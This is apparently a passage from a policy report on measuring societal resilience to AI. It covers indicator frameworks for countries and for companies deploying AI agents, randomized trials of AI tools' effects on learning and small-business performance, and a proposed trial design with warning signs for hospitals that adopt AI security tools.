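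Some of the other indicators are weak substitutes. The framework estimates the supply of security professionals from the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so a game developer counts as much as someone who defends a power station. One entry is apparently a B− that Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies. More importantly, nobody has shown that countries with better indicators suffer less harm from AI. The researchers assigned no weights or overall score, and they call the framework a preliminary input to planning. It can help a government notice that it has no rule on screening DNA orders, as it did for Australia, but it can't yet show whether a release made the country safer.

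### Companies that deploy AI agents

A country's resilience also depends on firms that sell AI agents. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to measure what such a company adds to or takes from society's resilience.

The indicators are based on a list of priority safety measures for AI agents drawn up by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Each measure was classified by whether it mainly affected background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm, and the measures were grouped into indicators. There were too few for vulnerability and for lasting change, so one was added on how critical the company's deployments are and another on the defensive tools it provides. Of the resulting 16 indicators, four concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without approval; four concern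 coping, such as whether users can halt an agent and reverse its mistakes; and eight concern adaptation.

Simons and colleagues tried the indicators on Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. The documents covered identity checks for AI agents, testing and defensive security products well. They contained little about disclosing incidents or compensating people harmed by agents, and no commitment to an emergency shutdown. Coverage was best where protecting society also suited Microsoft's product strategy.

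Simons and colleagues studied only what Microsoft has published, so they couldn't check whether the company carries out the measures it describes, or rule out measures it keeps private. They also haven't tested whether two people would sort the same passages the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. Until somebody tests these things, a company could presumably improve its profile by writing more.

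### What happened when researchers took the AI away

Indicators can show that something changed, but not that access to AI caused it. To test whether it did, researchers can randomly choose who gets an AI tool. The most useful trials come from education and small business, where researchers can also see how people manage without the tool.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned about fifty maths classes to three groups. One had only books and notes, one had a plain chat program running OpenAI's GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 with teaching safeguards. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with their group's resources, and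 then everyone took a closed-book exam.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the underlying scores. For each tool, the table shows the average score of the group without AI plus the tool's estimated effect, out of 100.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with teaching safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

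Access to AI without safeguards raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%. Students whose AI had safeguards did more than twice as well in practice as those without AI, but no better in the exam. Both tools would have looked successful if only practice scores had been measured.

The evidence suggested that plain GPT-4 harmed learning mainly because students used it as a "crutch", rather than because of its mistakes, although it answered only about half the practice problems correctly. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The safeguarded version gave hints instead, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common errors. Together these changes prevented the harm, but the trial can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' material.

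A trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya shows how unevenly access to AI can help. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. They surveyed the owners four times over the next two months about revenue and profit. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

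The average combined opposite results. Owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost nearly 10%, while the stronger half gained about 15%, though the evidence for that gain was weaker. In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues thought the owners of the weaker businesses had asked about harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they found that the two groups' questions and the advice they received did not differ in this way, and attributed the gap to which advice the owners chose to carry out. Eighty per cent of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, so more experienced users might have chosen better.

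### Whether the pattern holds in newer trials

Both trials took place in 2023, and later results are more mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes in spring 2025 to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, and the others could not use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had studied without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to ChatGPT raised scores by 7.2 percentage points. A week later, the average without access was 50.0% and the gain from access was 3.9 points, though that result was less certain.

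Removing a plain chatbot doesn't always reveal a loss. The gain on the first test may be overstated, because students with access were more likely to break the rules during that test. The gain fell by almost half when Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted breaking the rules. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

Other recent experiments found that people performed worse once they lost access to AI they had been using. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems. After losing the AI, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for those who had never had it, and they skipped more problems.

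The difference seems to depend largely on what people ask the AI to do. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage a week later. Only about seven students did this, and they chose to, so the evidence is thin. Experiments that randomly steer people towards asking for hints or explanations give stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steering raised later scores.

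Study time matters too. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, but students at home can use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge, using millions of records from a commercial maths platform. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so other changes may have contributed to these results.

Newer studies also found uneven effects, as in Kenya. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) found that people studying a technical subject did better on average with AI, but their gains depended on how well they could question the model and check its answers. Giving them concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas fit together, narrowed these differences. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI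 narrowed the gap between less and more educated people during a work task. An education gap remained when participants then had to explain the problem without AI, as if their boss had asked.

So plain access still doesn't reliably leave people more capable on their own, although it harms them less consistently than the Turkish trial suggested. GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A more accurate model should help people more while they have it, but it also makes leaving the work to the AI more tempting. Two trials will add evidence on business owners. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* describes a trial of AI mentors that should run until December 2027, and *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) registers a Chilean trial of a short course in using AI.

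### A trial for hospitals

A health ministry could use this design to test whether an AI security tool protects hospitals. The tool might sort alerts, rank updates by urgency and draft instructions for installing them. Hospitals that share a network or a supplier would have to be assigned together, since one hospital's repairs could protect the others. Otis and colleagues grouped business owners by earlier performance before assigning them. The ministry could similarly group hospitals by size to see what happened to the weakest.

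One group would receive the tool and a short introduction. A second would receive the tool, a technician for one day a week, agreed times for restarting machines, and training in checking the tool's advice. Staff in this group could also write down their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's, to discourage them from simply accepting its answer. A third group would carry on as before and get the tool when the trial ended.

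A fourth group with the support but no tool would be worth adding. Without it, if the hospitals with both did best, nobody would know whether they had needed AI. The table shows invented results for the share of urgent updates that hospitals install within 14 days.

| | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI tool | 40% | 55% |
| With the AI tool | 44% | 70% |

Here the tool alone adds 4 points and support alone adds 15, so hospitals with both would reach 59% if the two effects simply added up. They reached 70%, which means that each makes the other more useful. If they had reached only 58%, the tool would have added 3 points to what the technicians achieved, and the ministry might prefer to hire more technicians.

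Real attacks are too rare to be the main outcome measure. If 10% of hospitals suffered a serious attack each year and the tool halved that, the ministry would need about 430 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an outcome that can be measured at every hospital each month, such as time to repair, about 63 in each group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Four groups would then need about 250 hospitals in total, and more if many of them share suppliers. Approved testers could also simulate attacks on dates the staff don't know, to measure how far an intruder gets and how quickly the hospital responds.

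After six months and again after twelve, every hospital would go through a withdrawal test, in which staff investigate a staged break-in and restore records from backups without the AI tool. They would work on a copy of their systems, so patients would not be at risk. Staff may do worse without the tool than with it just because it is a useful aid, so the important comparison is with hospitals that never had it. Staff who do worse than their colleagues there have lost knowledge they would otherwise have.

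Some loss of skill could still be worth accepting. Suppose technicians behaved like the Turkish students, doing 48% better with plain access and 17% worse after losing it. Their average performance would improve as long as the tool worked more than about 26% of the time. But an average gives every day equal weight, and an attacker can choose a day when the tool is down, or cause the failure. The ministry should therefore judge the withdrawal test by whether patients would still get urgent care, not by average output.

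Water utilities could use nearly the same design. Operators would practise on a simulator, and the main outcome measured would be hours of safe supply. A withdrawal test would also show whether they could still run the pumps by hand.

The trial could mislead the ministry if criminals moved from protected hospitals to unprotected ones. The protected group would look better while the country lost as much as before. Assigning whole regions to each group, and counting attacks on hospitals outside the trial, would help detect this. The weaker Kenyan owners lost money, so the trial also needs a rule for stopping early if the smallest hospitals start to do worse. Whoever sells the tool shouldn't apply that rule or analyse the results.

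### Signs that access is failing

Most hospitals will get AI tools without a trial, but a regulator can still watch for trouble. The first sign is a growing backlog of unrepaired flaws. If a supplier confirms 50 serious flaws a month and repairs 40, the backlog grows by 120 a year, however good its search tool is. A backlog can also grow because a better tool is finding old flaws, so the age of the serious ones matters more than their number. If the oldest stay open for months while new reports keep coming in, the supplier probably needs engineers to repair flaws more than it needs another search.

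Losses can also shift to the organisations least equipped to handle them. Suppose annual losses fall from $10 million to $4 million at a country's large hospitals and rise from $5 million to $9 million at its small clinics. The national total has fallen by $2 million, but the clinics' share has risen from a third to more than two-thirds. Insurance claims grouped by size of organisation would show some of this shift. The smallest clinics may have no insurance and may never report an attack, so the regulator would have to survey some of them directly.

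Asking staff whether they have lost skills is unlikely to reveal the loss. The Turkish students with plain access did worse in the exam but didn't think they had. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students without AI thought it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Drill results are better evidence, particularly for new staff who have never done the job without the tool. If staff take longer without AI from one drill to the next, they need regular work without it. America's aviation regulator similarly recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot.

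Many hospitals failing at once is the hardest sign to see from inside one of them, because each sees only its own fault. To detect it, the regulator would have to record which model, supplier and data centre each affected hospital relied on, and look for matches within hours. When sixty hospitals lose the same service for one hour, they suffer little harm, but the outage shows how they might all lose it for a week. A regional drill that switched off one supplier for every hospital would show whether hospitals that plan to send patients to each other could still do so when all of them had lost the service.
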